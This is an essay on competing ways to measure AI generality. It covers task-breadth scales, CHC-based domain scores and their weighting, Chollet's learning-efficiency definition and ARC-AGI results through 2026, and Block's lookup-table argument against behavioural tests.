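This measures how far an agent's successes lie from their own average difficulty. Two more systems illustrate the difference. C solves everything up to difficulty 10. D is an unusual specialist that solves everything from difficulty 5 to 10 but fails everything below 5.

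| System | Solves | Capability | Generality, 2021 formula | Generality, 2025 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everything up to 5 | 5 | Infinite | 0.31 |
| B | Half of everything up to 10 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| C | Everything up to 10 | 10 | Infinite | 0.11 |
| D | Only problems from 5 to 10 | 5 | 0.14 | 0.31 |

The 2025 formula gives C the lowest generality of the four, even though C solves everything that the others solve. With a clean cut-off at difficulty k, the squared spread is k³/12, so the formula rates a system as less general the more it can do. It also can't distinguish A from D, because the result doesn't depend on whether the successes are at the easy end. Dividing by the area would not fix the formula, because k²/12 still grows with k. Dhar and colleagues' verbal description of a small spread is success on the easier problems followed by a clean decline. That description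 fits the 2021 formula, so the fault is probably in their equation rather than the idea.

The 2021 version has its own odd consequence, which is that a system that solves every trivial problem and no others is infinitely general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accept this because they want to separate generality from capability, and they give the example of an assistant that does a wide range of simple things and nothing else. For comparisons, they rescale generality to run from −1 to +1. If difficulties go up to 10, system D scores −1, B scores 0, and A scores +1.

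In experiments, the measure detected a kind of narrowness that total scores would miss. The team compared 48 people and 12 computer programs on letter series, in which the solver has to continue or complete a pattern of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions did very well overall but were less general than most people, because they solved difficult series of the type they were built for and failed easy series of other types. Capability and generality were also almost uncorrelated among 496 people solving mazes, with a correlation of 0.03.

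All of these tests used one type of problem at a time, with an obvious measure of difficulty, such as the number of scents a rat had to remember. Even then, the choice of measure can change the result. Among 419 classifiers tested on a standard exercise in classifying iris flowers, the most general program under one measure of difficulty was not the most general under another. Putting chess positions and French sentences on a single scale of difficulty would be much harder. If difficulty is defined by how many test-takers fail, it depends on who takes the test. Nearly everyone finds it hard to multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head, but any calculator can do it easily.

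### Graded scales

People who classify real systems mostly use coarser scales based on human performance. The best known, Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), rates performance separately from generality. A system is "emerging" if it equals or somewhat outperforms an unskilled person, "competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th and "virtuoso" at the 99th. The top level is "superhuman". Each level has a narrow category, for systems with a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and a general one, for systems with a wide range of non-physical tasks.

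Morris and colleagues classified the language models of 2023 as both general and narrow AI. They rated ChatGPT and its rivals as emerging AGI overall, because the models performed at that level on most tasks, but as competent narrow AI for short essays and simple programs. The two ratings are consistent because a general rating depends on the minimum level a system achieves over most tasks, whereas a narrow rating can refer to just a few. In their scheme, "narrow" therefore sometimes describes a selection of tasks rather than the whole system.

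The scheme was partly a response to Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who had argued that the leading models of 2023 were already AGI. They thought generality was the key property, and the models could discuss almost any topic, work in many languages and learn from a few examples. Morris and colleagues agreed that generality was crucial, but replied that a model that can do mathematics but isn't reliably correct isn't yet general at a useful level of performance.

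*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades generality by breadth alone, from G.0 for a system that can do nothing to G.5 for one that can do every human cognitive task. AlphaGo is G.1 because it plays one game. A Waymo self-driving car is G.2 because driving involves several closely related tasks. ChatGPT-3.5 and the later, stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both G.3 because they succeed in several different domains. G.4 requires success in most human cognitive domains.

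This scale treats "narrow" and "general" as a matter of degree, which suits the examples well. But the grades are so wide that two models of very different ability share G.3, and the step to G.4 depends on how someone divides human thought into domains. The scale also leaves open what counts as one system. Each trained AlphaZero network would be G.1, but the learning method that produced them all might be G.2.

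Hendrycks and colleagues offer the most detailed scale. They take ten broad domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Each domain counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means matching a well-educated adult.

| Domain (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
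| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

On the smaller components, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction and planning, half marks for working out a rule from examples, and none for "adaptation", which means inferring an unstated rule from feedback on one's guesses. In long-term memory retrieval, it got four of the six points for fluency and none of the four for avoiding made-up facts. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that current systems are narrower than well-educated people overall but far better at some specific tasks.

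Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that strengths can disguise weaknesses. A model that can't store new memories can reread a very long record of earlier work each time, and a model with an unreliable memory for facts can search the web. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and don't count them as the missing abilities.

Google DeepMind has since proposed the opposite policy on tools. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing a system together with any built-in tools. They argue that developers often don't disclose the separate parts, and that results for the model alone wouldn't represent what people use. They admit that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if picking up a calculator made a person more intelligent. A chatbot that keeps notes on past conversations in a file could therefore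 get credit for memory from Burnell and colleagues but not from Hendrycks and colleagues.

Burnell and colleagues propose ranking a system against a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, separately for each of ten faculties. Their list overlaps with Hendrycks and colleagues' list but adds metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and social cognition. It leaves out speed, which they would measure separately. So far they have published profiles only for imaginary systems.

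The comparison group matters as much as the list of tasks. Suppose a model writes French as well as the median fluent speaker. Morris and colleagues would compare it only with people who have the skill, so it would be at the 50th percentile. Among adults in a country where few people speak French, it might be at the 98th.

### Models of late 2026

GPT-5 is more than a year old, and the leading models of late 2026 are stronger, so its 57% no longer describes what AI can do. The scale also can't measure some of the improvement, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. Later models can't score higher in those areas, however far they surpass an educated adult.

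Language models' clearest strengths are in work they can do through text or code, such as building a game or playing one by writing programs. Speed remains a weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores dropped on games that didn't pause, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 only three points out of ten for speed. It earned those points for reading, writing and doing simple sums quickly, and got none for tasks such as reacting quickly or moving a pointer.

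An uneven profile like this fits Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's G.3 well. Whether the best models have reached G.4 depends on what score counts as success in a domain. With a threshold of 40%, GPT-5 succeeded in eight of the ten domains, a clear majority, but with a threshold of 50% it succeeded in only five, which is not a majority.

### One set of scores, several verdicts

Weights make a similar difference, even when all ten of GPT-5's scores are counted. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each carry 25% and the other seven domains share the rest equally, GPT-5 gets 82.5%. If the two long-term memory domains, vision, and speed each carry 20% and the other six share the rest equally, it gets 37%. A reader could take the first total to mean that the system is close to an educated adult, and the second to mean that it has severe impairments.

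Someone choosing a writing assistant might prefer the first weighting, and someone choosing a colleague to work alongside for months might prefer the second. Hendrycks and colleagues use equal weights to favour breadth, but they acknowledge that other schemes could be reasonable and recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, an audit of AGI definitions, points out that the psychological theory, which was not designed to decide whether a machine is generally intelligent, fixes the list of domains but not their weights.

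Leaving a domain out gives it a weight of zero. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skills because they want to measure the mind rather than the body's equipment. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but gives half the total to sensorimotor skill, on the ground that the body is central to human thought. A system that averages 80% on cognitive tasks and can't move anything would score 80% if physical skills didn't count and 40% if they counted for half.

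Even with the domains and weights fixed, the verdict depends on how the scores are combined. An ordinary average lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system with no long-term memory could then look general. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

AGI(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

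The s values are the ten domain scores. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. The result is the geometric mean at p = 0, where the formula needs a separate definition, and the harmonic mean at p = −1. Fourati's preferred measure averages the results for all p from −1 to 1. He applied it to Hendrycks and colleagues' scores, using an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5.

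| Way of combining the scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all p from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

The same test results thus put GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI, less than a quarter of the way, or nowhere, depending on how they are averaged. Fourati defends the stricter measures by arguing that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for instance, and a complex machine can do only as much as its weakest part allows. He adds that 24% is close to GPT-5's results of about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles. This is weak support, because a different benchmark could have matched the ordinary average just as well.

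Some of the strict results are also artefacts of how Fourati handles zeros. A geometric mean is zero whenever any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. This gives GPT-5 a result of 16%, but using one hundredth instead would give the same profile about 39%. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0% to 30%, as Fourati imagines for a future model, the ordinary average would rise by three points, while the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

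The harmonic mean is the wrong measure for deciding whether language models are narrow, because GPT-5 and a chess engine both score zero on it. A person who had lost the ability to form new memories but could still talk, read and reason would also score zero. That person would be badly impaired, but not narrow in the way a chess engine is.

The choice of weights matters much less when comparing a language model with a narrow system. A calculator could earn at most three of Hendrycks and colleagues' hundred points, two for arithmetic and one for doing it quickly. Any scheme that gives a reasonable share to several cognitive domains will put GPT-5 far above a calculator. The two would score similarly only if nearly all the weight went to tasks that both fail, such as physical work. So under most weightings, language models perform a far wider range of tasks than a typical narrow system, but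 whether they are as general as a person depends heavily on the weights.

### The European Union's definition

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other systems. The Act does not list the tasks or set a test of competence. As a rough guide, its preamble suggests that a model with at least a billion weights, trained on a large amount of data without human labelling, should count as general.

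In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a more practical threshold. A model presumptively counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Act separately presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and adds more duties, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine providers.

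The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to the range of tasks it can perform. The guidelines allow for this by giving examples of models that fall outside the definition even though their training used 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold. One only transcribes speech, another only plays chess or video games, and another only models the weather. A network trained at that scale only on written chess moves would pass the threshold and generate text of a sort, but it would still be a chess program. A regulator would have to consider its range of tasks to establish that.

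## Measuring generality by the ability to learn new tasks

One reader of Scott Alexander's post about GPT-2's chess marvelled that the model could do something nobody had trained it to do. Another, Haru, replied in the comments on Slate Star Codex that GPT-2 had trained on chess, "from more games than you will ever see", and on more sentences than anyone could read. Haru thought it was good at learning but didn't "invent new competences from scratch". Haru was right about the quantity. Later that year, Noever and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-2 on 2.8 million games, while someone who played ten games a day for 60 years would play about 219,000.

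The same objection applies to newer models. A language model might do thousands of tasks only because its training data contain examples of thousands of tasks. A list of the tasks it performs doesn't show whether this is the case. Suppose two systems both translate French, play chess, do arithmetic and caption photographs, but one needed millions of examples of each task and the other learned each from a short lesson. Their lists would be identical, and the difference would appear only when someone gave them a fifth task to learn.

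François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that developers can give a program as much skill as they like at a known task by building in knowledge or adding training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores a huge number of situations, each with a good response, and handles any new situation by using the response to the most similar stored one. With enough entries, it could master any video game, because developers can generate as much data from a game as they want. But it would be useless at a game it had no entries for.

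Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 worked much the same way. His main example was OpenAI Five, which practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. It could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions took only days to find reliable ways to win.

### Chollet's definition

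Chollet defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The formula, slightly simplified, is

I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)]

The scope is the set of tasks that the system can learn and that the person measuring it cares about. Each task has a skill threshold, θ, and a value, ω, for reaching it. C is a course of practice that gets the system to the threshold, and p(C) is its probability, so a learner that succeeds only half the time gets less credit. Choosing ω raises the same problem as choosing weights for a list of tasks. Chollet accepts that the choice is subjective and recommends tasks that matter to people.

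P stands for priors, meaning whatever the system starts with that is relevant to the task. Chollet imagines the shortest program that performs the task well enough, and defines P as the fraction of that program the system's initial state already supplies. Even a large amount of irrelevant knowledge adds almost nothing to P.

E stands for experience, the relevant new information that the system receives during practice, measured on the same scale. If one learner absorbs a lesson in ten steps and another needs a hundred, the formula counts the steps each one needed.

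The last term, GD, is generalisation difficulty. It measures how much of the solution is missing from both the practice and the system's initial state. In Chollet's example, a learner sees that the point −0.75 on a line is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true, but that rule fails when −0.1 is also true. If it had worked on every later point, GD would have been zero.

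Now take two systems that reach exactly the same standard at a new card game. Both go through the same hundred practice hands, but system A has learned the game after ten, while system B needs them all. Suppose that P is 0.2 and GD is 0.5 for both, and that E is 0.3 for A and 2.3 for B:

A: 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1.0

B: 0.5 / (0.2 + 2.3) = 0.2

A gets five times B's score for this task, although their play afterwards looks the same. A third program, whose author had written in a winning strategy, would have a GD of zero and so score zero.

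Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly because, like Legg and Hutter's measure, they depend on shortest programs. Still, the formula clarifies Haru's objection. It gives a language model that has read millions of chess games little credit for playing chess. That doesn't mean the model would be slow to learn a game nobody has written about, and its knowledge of chess openings and French grammar would hardly reduce its credit for learning one. The only way to find out how quickly it would learn such a game is to test it on one.

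### Learning in training, in a prompt and after release

A language model can learn during training, which changes its weights. It can also learn afterwards from its prompt, normally without any change to its weights. Lasting learning after release would mean that something the model learned on Monday improved its work on Friday without anyone explaining it again.

An invented rule can illustrate in-context learning. A user types "table → ablet" and "stone → tones" and asks for the next word, "igloo". The obvious rule is to move the first letter to the end, which gives "glooi". Then the user adds "orange → rangeoz" and "echo → choez". Now the most likely rule is that words starting with a vowel also get a z, so the answer should be "glooiz". A model that changes its answer has learned from four examples, with no change to its weights. It does not retain the rule in a new conversation.

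The example also shows why novelty is hard to guarantee, since most "new" tasks partly resemble familiar ones. This exact rule is probably in nobody's training data, but it resembles pig Latin, the children's code in which speakers move the start of a word to its end. A model trained on text about pig Latin would therefore find the rule easier to learn.

Chollet separates an intelligent system, which learns, from the "skill program" it produces, much as Alexander separated AlphaZero's learning algorithm from its strategies. In-context learning complicates this distinction because training produces a language model that can itself learn. A model may therefore learn quickly in use even if it learned slowly in training.

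By 2026, some systems could learn a good deal within a single task. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that work out unfamiliar games by trying a few actions at a time. The agents record confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, which remain available when the model's context, the text it can take in at once, fills up. The model's weights are never trained on the test games.

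Notes like these are a partial substitute for lasting learning. They work well for facts and procedures that a model can put into words, but the model has to find and reread the notes each time, and they are less likely to help with a skill that needs practice. The 2026 results described here come from better notes and better use of context, so they aren't evidence that models can now store long-term memories, which GPT-5 failed to do. Further training of the weights after release is possible in principle, but it could interfere with older abilities.

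### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet published his definition with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, whose first version is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task has an average of 3.3 worked examples, in which one grid of coloured squares turns into another. The test-taker must infer the rule and draw the output for a new grid, which includes working out the output's height and width. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30, with up to ten colours. The test-taker gets three attempts and learns only whether each is right or wrong.

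The design is meant to control the terms in the formula. Every task has its own rule, so earlier practice shouldn't supply the answer. Providing only a few worked examples limits experience. To keep priors equal, the tasks require only what some psychologists think people are born with, such as the expectation that objects persist and a sense of small numbers and simple geometry. They contain no words or learned symbols such as arrows.

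Human scores depend on who takes the test. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%. In a separate study, 1,729 people recruited online averaged 76% on the training tasks and 64% on the public evaluation tasks. A program that scores 80% could therefore be above or below "human level".

For several years, making language models larger did little to raise their scores, because a model that answered immediately could seldom work out an unfamiliar rule. Large gains came when developers trained models to reason at length before answering, or let programs adapt to each puzzle. ARC Prize (2024), the foundation that now runs the tests, reported that the best score in the 2024 competition rose from 33% to 55.5%.

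ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, kept the grids but made the rules harder. About nine or ten people attempted each task, and the organisers kept a task only if at least two of them solved it within two attempts. This shows that people can solve every task, but it doesn't measure how well the average person does, because a task that seven out of nine people failed could still qualify.

Progress was fast. The winning entry in 2025 scored 24% on the private tasks at 20 cents per task, which ARC Prize called a new record. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the next year's competition with 91.25%, and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Frieder's system reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard, using an open model on four modest graphics chips with no internet connection. In this system, several agents each wrote and tested programs to transform the grids,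 and another component revised their answers.

### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. An agent sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and a set of allowed actions, with no instructions and no stated goal. It has to find out what the actions do, guess what counts as winning, and plan. This version is closer to Chollet's definition than the earlier tests, because the agent has to gather its own experience and the score depends on how much experience it uses.

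Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the scoring compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with a baseline from first-time human players. If the baseline is 40 actions, an agent gets full marks for finishing the level in 40 and fewer marks for finishing in 80. A total of 100% means the agent completed every level of every game in no more actions than the human baseline.

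At launch, the best language model scored 0.51% on a set of games that the organisers don't publish. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. These are the best results for some leading models:

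| Model (2026) | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to the developer's system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | No score reported |

The two set-ups differ mainly in memory. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when its earlier reasoning was available, while no leading model had got past the first level in the standard set-up.

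The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, seems to give too much credit to the harness, the software surrounding the model. The adapted set-up has no information about the games and can't work out a rule. People also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so in this respect the adapted set-up gives a fairer comparison with a human player. The standard set-up is better for comparing models from different developers. The gap between the two set-ups' scores shows that these models depend heavily on keeping a record of their own reasoning, which fits their weakness at lasting memory.

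Zeng and colleagues' harness gives the model more help. It has the model write each game's mechanics as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With this harness, unchanged models scored 95% to 99% on the public games. When Claude Opus 4.8 scored below 80 on a game, the team reran the game with Fable 5. When GPT-5.6 Sol did, they reran it at a higher reasoning setting. They kept the better result for each game, which can only have helped the totals. The developers supplied a general strategy for learning, and Chollet's formula would count at least part of that strategy as priors.

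Astra seems to have needed less prompting to do something similar. ARC Prize found that it turned unfamiliar games into logical rules and invented a shorthand for them that recorded details such as the level, the orientation of a hub and the lengths of mechanisms. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit models like these. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the result impressive but says the key question is how robust the ability is. He expects problems with open-ended real-world tasks, where it is often unclear whether an answer is right.

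A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that a system can learn the rules of a small, self-contained world in about as few actions as a person. It is weaker evidence that the system could learn a job in which feedback takes months and the rules keep changing. The score counts only actions taken in the game, so it leaves out what the model learned beforehand, which might include a great deal about how games usually work.

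### Memorised answers and new problems

Training data can also contain the test itself, a problem called contamination. ARC tasks are vulnerable because many are public. *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of the foundation's analysis, mentions as one sign of contamination that models used the correct ARC colours without being told what they were. The puzzle files represent colours as numbers, so a model that matches the numbers to the right colours has probably seen ARC material in training. That exposure would make the format familiar, though it wouldn't give the model the answer to an unseen puzzle.

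The organisers' main defence against memorisation is to hide some of the tasks, since, as ARC Prize notes, nobody can memorise games from a hidden set. Comparing scores on hidden and public games also gives a rough check on memorisation. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the hidden ones. Some of the gap could come from exposure to the public games, although the two sets may also differ in difficulty. Scores of 95% and above on public games need more caution because developers can refine their methods on those games.

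Another approach is to control everything the model has seen. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from random weights in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It saw only ARC puzzles, with the test answers removed, so it couldn't have picked up solutions from the web. It solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. It must therefore have worked out some puzzles whose answers it hadn't seen, though Vakde says every concept in the evaluation tasks also appears in the training tasks.

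The experiment also shows that a good ARC score doesn't establish that a system is general unless the system can also learn other kinds of tasks. Vakde's network wasn't trained on text and does only grid puzzles, so its range of tasks is extremely narrow. Yet it does far better on ARC-AGI-1 than many language models did.

A language model that solves an open problem in mathematics cannot have memorised the solution, because nobody had found one. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. Faisal mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Such results contradict the claim that language models only retrieve answers from their training data.

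But solving a new problem is different from learning a new kind of task. The training data contain a great deal of mathematics, so a model that proves a new theorem is using a skill it has practiced more than any person has. In July 2026, Sol, which had settled the conjecture, scored below 8% on simple games with unfamiliar rules. Its memory settings explain much of the low score, but the contrast still suggests that solving hard problems in a familiar field and learning an unfamiliar task are separate abilities, and that a model can be far ahead in only one of them.

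### Whether slow learning matters

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues, who argued in 2026 that language models already have general intelligence, disagree that learning efficiency should count. They say that learning slowly doesn't lessen the skill a learner ends up with. A chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as much a master as one who took five. By the same reasoning, a model that can write French has that skill even if it needed trillions of words to learn it.

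This is correct about skill, and Chollet would agree. His objection is that he set out to measure how efficiently a system learns, which can't be determined from how good it eventually became. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who also prefers adaptability to a fixed list of skills, could make the same objection.

Chollet also distrusts the comparison with a chess master because chess skill is evidence of a much broader ability in a person but not necessarily in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, which they could have applied to law or the violin instead. A machine may play well using a method that works only on board games. Anyone can test a language model more directly by giving it an invented rule or an unfamiliar game and seeing what it does.

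The efficiency measure also has problems. "Slow" could refer to examples, hours, energy or money. AlphaZero played far more games than any human master, but it overtook Stockfish within four hours. Chollet discusses time, energy and computation as alternatives, but chooses information because he thinks it is most useful for research. He also says that his definition isn't the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, similarly argues that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, but that the ordinary idea of intelligence probably includes more.

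Which measure matters depends on what someone wants to know. A translation agency checking whether a model can translate French today doesn't need to know how many sentences it trained on. That number matters more if the model has to learn a language with only a few hundred recorded sentences. In board games, developers can make up for slow learning by generating more practice, but they can't do that for every task. Chollet cites a study in which 30 million driving situations weren't enough for a neural network to learn to drive by imitation, and the rarest situations on a real road are often the dangerous ones.

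## The case for judging by mechanism

Counting a system's tasks and measuring how quickly it learns new ones are both ways of judging it by its behavior. Many critics of language models think this isn't enough, because two systems can behave alike for very different reasons. Suppose one program stores the product of every pair of whole numbers up to 100, and another does long multiplication. No test with numbers up to 100 can tell them apart, but anyone who had read the code could predict that only the second can work out 101 × 7.

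The best practical reason to judge a system by its mechanism is that tests cover a limited number of cases, and the mechanism determines what the system will do in the rest. Some philosophers add that intelligence consists partly in how a system produces its answers, so a system with the wrong sort of process would not be intelligent even if its answers were always good. Critics who make the practical argument should be able to say where a system will fail, while those who make only the philosophical argument need not expect it to fail at all.

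### Four meanings of "mechanism"

When a language model adds 36 and 59, "mechanism" could mean at least four things:

| Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|
| Training objective | Predicting the next piece of text |
| Basic operation | Matrix multiplication, repeated many times |
| Learned algorithm | The steps by which the trained network gets 95 |
| Way of learning | Small adjustments to the weights over an enormous amount of text |

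The learned algorithm matters most for predicting whether the model will get the next sum right. The other three rows would be the same whether the model had memorised this sum or learned to carry digits.

Some critics rely on the training objective. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, replies to Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues' argument that language models already have human-level intelligence. Vannacci argues that people designed these models and know that they work by "statistical optimization of token prediction" (a token is a piece of text). In Vannacci's view, this explains the models' behaviour without supposing that they understand anything, whereas nobody has a similar explanation for human behaviour. On this view, establishing that a system has general intelligence would require evidence that its known mechanism can't fully account for what it does.

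Saying that a model predicts text can't explain why it adds correctly, because models that add incorrectly also predict text. A full explanation would have to include what the network learned. Vannacci acknowledges that the steps behind a model's output are hard to retrace, but those steps are the learned algorithm, which is the part in dispute.

Bonard (2024), in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, makes a similar point about goals. The philosopher David Chalmers wrote that GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, did not seem to have goals beyond completing text. Bonard replies that training could have produced intermediate goals, such as working out what a writer means, because that may be the easiest way to predict what the writer will say next. He claims only that the training objective doesn't rule this out, not that it happened.

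Other critics argue from how models learn. In a 2021 argument that Bonard discusses, Landgrebe and Smith hold that people can learn a language only because they already know a good deal, such as the difference between an object and a process. Transformers begin training without this knowledge, so Landgrebe and Smith conclude that these models can't genuinely communicate. Bonard answers that even if people need the knowledge beforehand, a transformer might acquire it during training.

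A few criticisms come close to relying on the basic operation. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Elisa Freschi wrote that when a model gets a fact wrong, "it just picks the wrong statistic correlate". That roughly describes the step a model repeats for every word, including when it gets the fact right. The stronger criticisms are about the learned algorithm, and the best known is older than language models.

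### Block's look-up table machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues against the view that intelligence is simply a capacity for certain behaviour. In Alan Turing's test, which is one version of this view, a machine passes if a judge who types questions to it and to a person can't tell which is which. Block points out that judges are easy to fool. ELIZA, a 1966 program of about two hundred lines, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords. If a user mentioned a father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Its creator's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

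Block therefore replaced the judge with a stricter condition, under which a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to anything anyone might type, including remarks nobody actually makes. He then described a machine that meets this condition.

A large team of programmers lists every conversation that could be typed within an hour and in which the machine's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine what one person, Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. When a user types sentence A, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the user replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way until the hour ends.

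Every reply from Block's machine would make sense, but he thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones seems brilliant until someone learns that he is copying the moves.

In a footnote, Block says that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its tapes had come into existence by cosmic accident, with no programmers to copy, because it would still only be searching a list. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it.

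Block holds that at least one kind of processing rules out intelligence, but he allows that intelligent beings may work in different ways. He imagines Martians who trade with people, write for their journals and make films they enjoy, but whose psychology turns out to be very different from that of humans. Calling the Martians unintelligent for that reason would, he says, be "crude human chauvinism". He judges the list-searching machine differently because its processing lacks "richness", though he admits he can't say much about what richness is.

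Block's argument is also about intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason, not generality. The machine could discuss history, tax law or French grammar for an hour, so it could do an enormous range of tasks. If Block is right, a system can be very broad without being intelligent. That would be a good reason not to call it an artificial general *intelligence*, but it wouldn't be a reason to call it narrow.

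### Whether the table's size matters

A common reply is that no such table could exist. Take conversations of only 100 words, with a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000 choices for each position, so the number of entries is

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, points out that the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store 10³²⁰ entries. Most of these word sequences are nonsense, but even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are atoms. Block considered an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ for an hour's conversation, based on 100 sentences with 10¹⁵ meaningful possibilities for each.

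He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. In the Daily Nous comments, the philosopher Tim Maudlin likewise called the point about the table's size "true but beside the point". He argued that showing an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour leaves open how large such a system has to be. He took language models as proof that it needn't be larger than the visible universe.

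Maudlin is right that size can't rescue the definition. But his remark about language models assumes that they are unintelligent, which the argument was supposed to show. Size still matters when we use behaviour as evidence. If no table could be large enough, anything that can converse sensibly about any topic for an hour must use a more compact method. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each stores 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so it can't contain 10⁴⁰⁰ replies.

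A machine that mixes storage and tricks is a more realistic worry. Block suggests that a fairly small set of stored conversations, plus some of ELIZA's methods, might do as well as most people, who get bored and misread questions. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, make a similar point about GPT-4. Its training text probably included so many dialogues and exam questions that it could answer some new ones by nearly reproducing old answers. They propose treating this as the null hypothesis, the default assumption until evidence refutes it. They think the evidence does refute it, because models also blend patterns from their training into new outputs.

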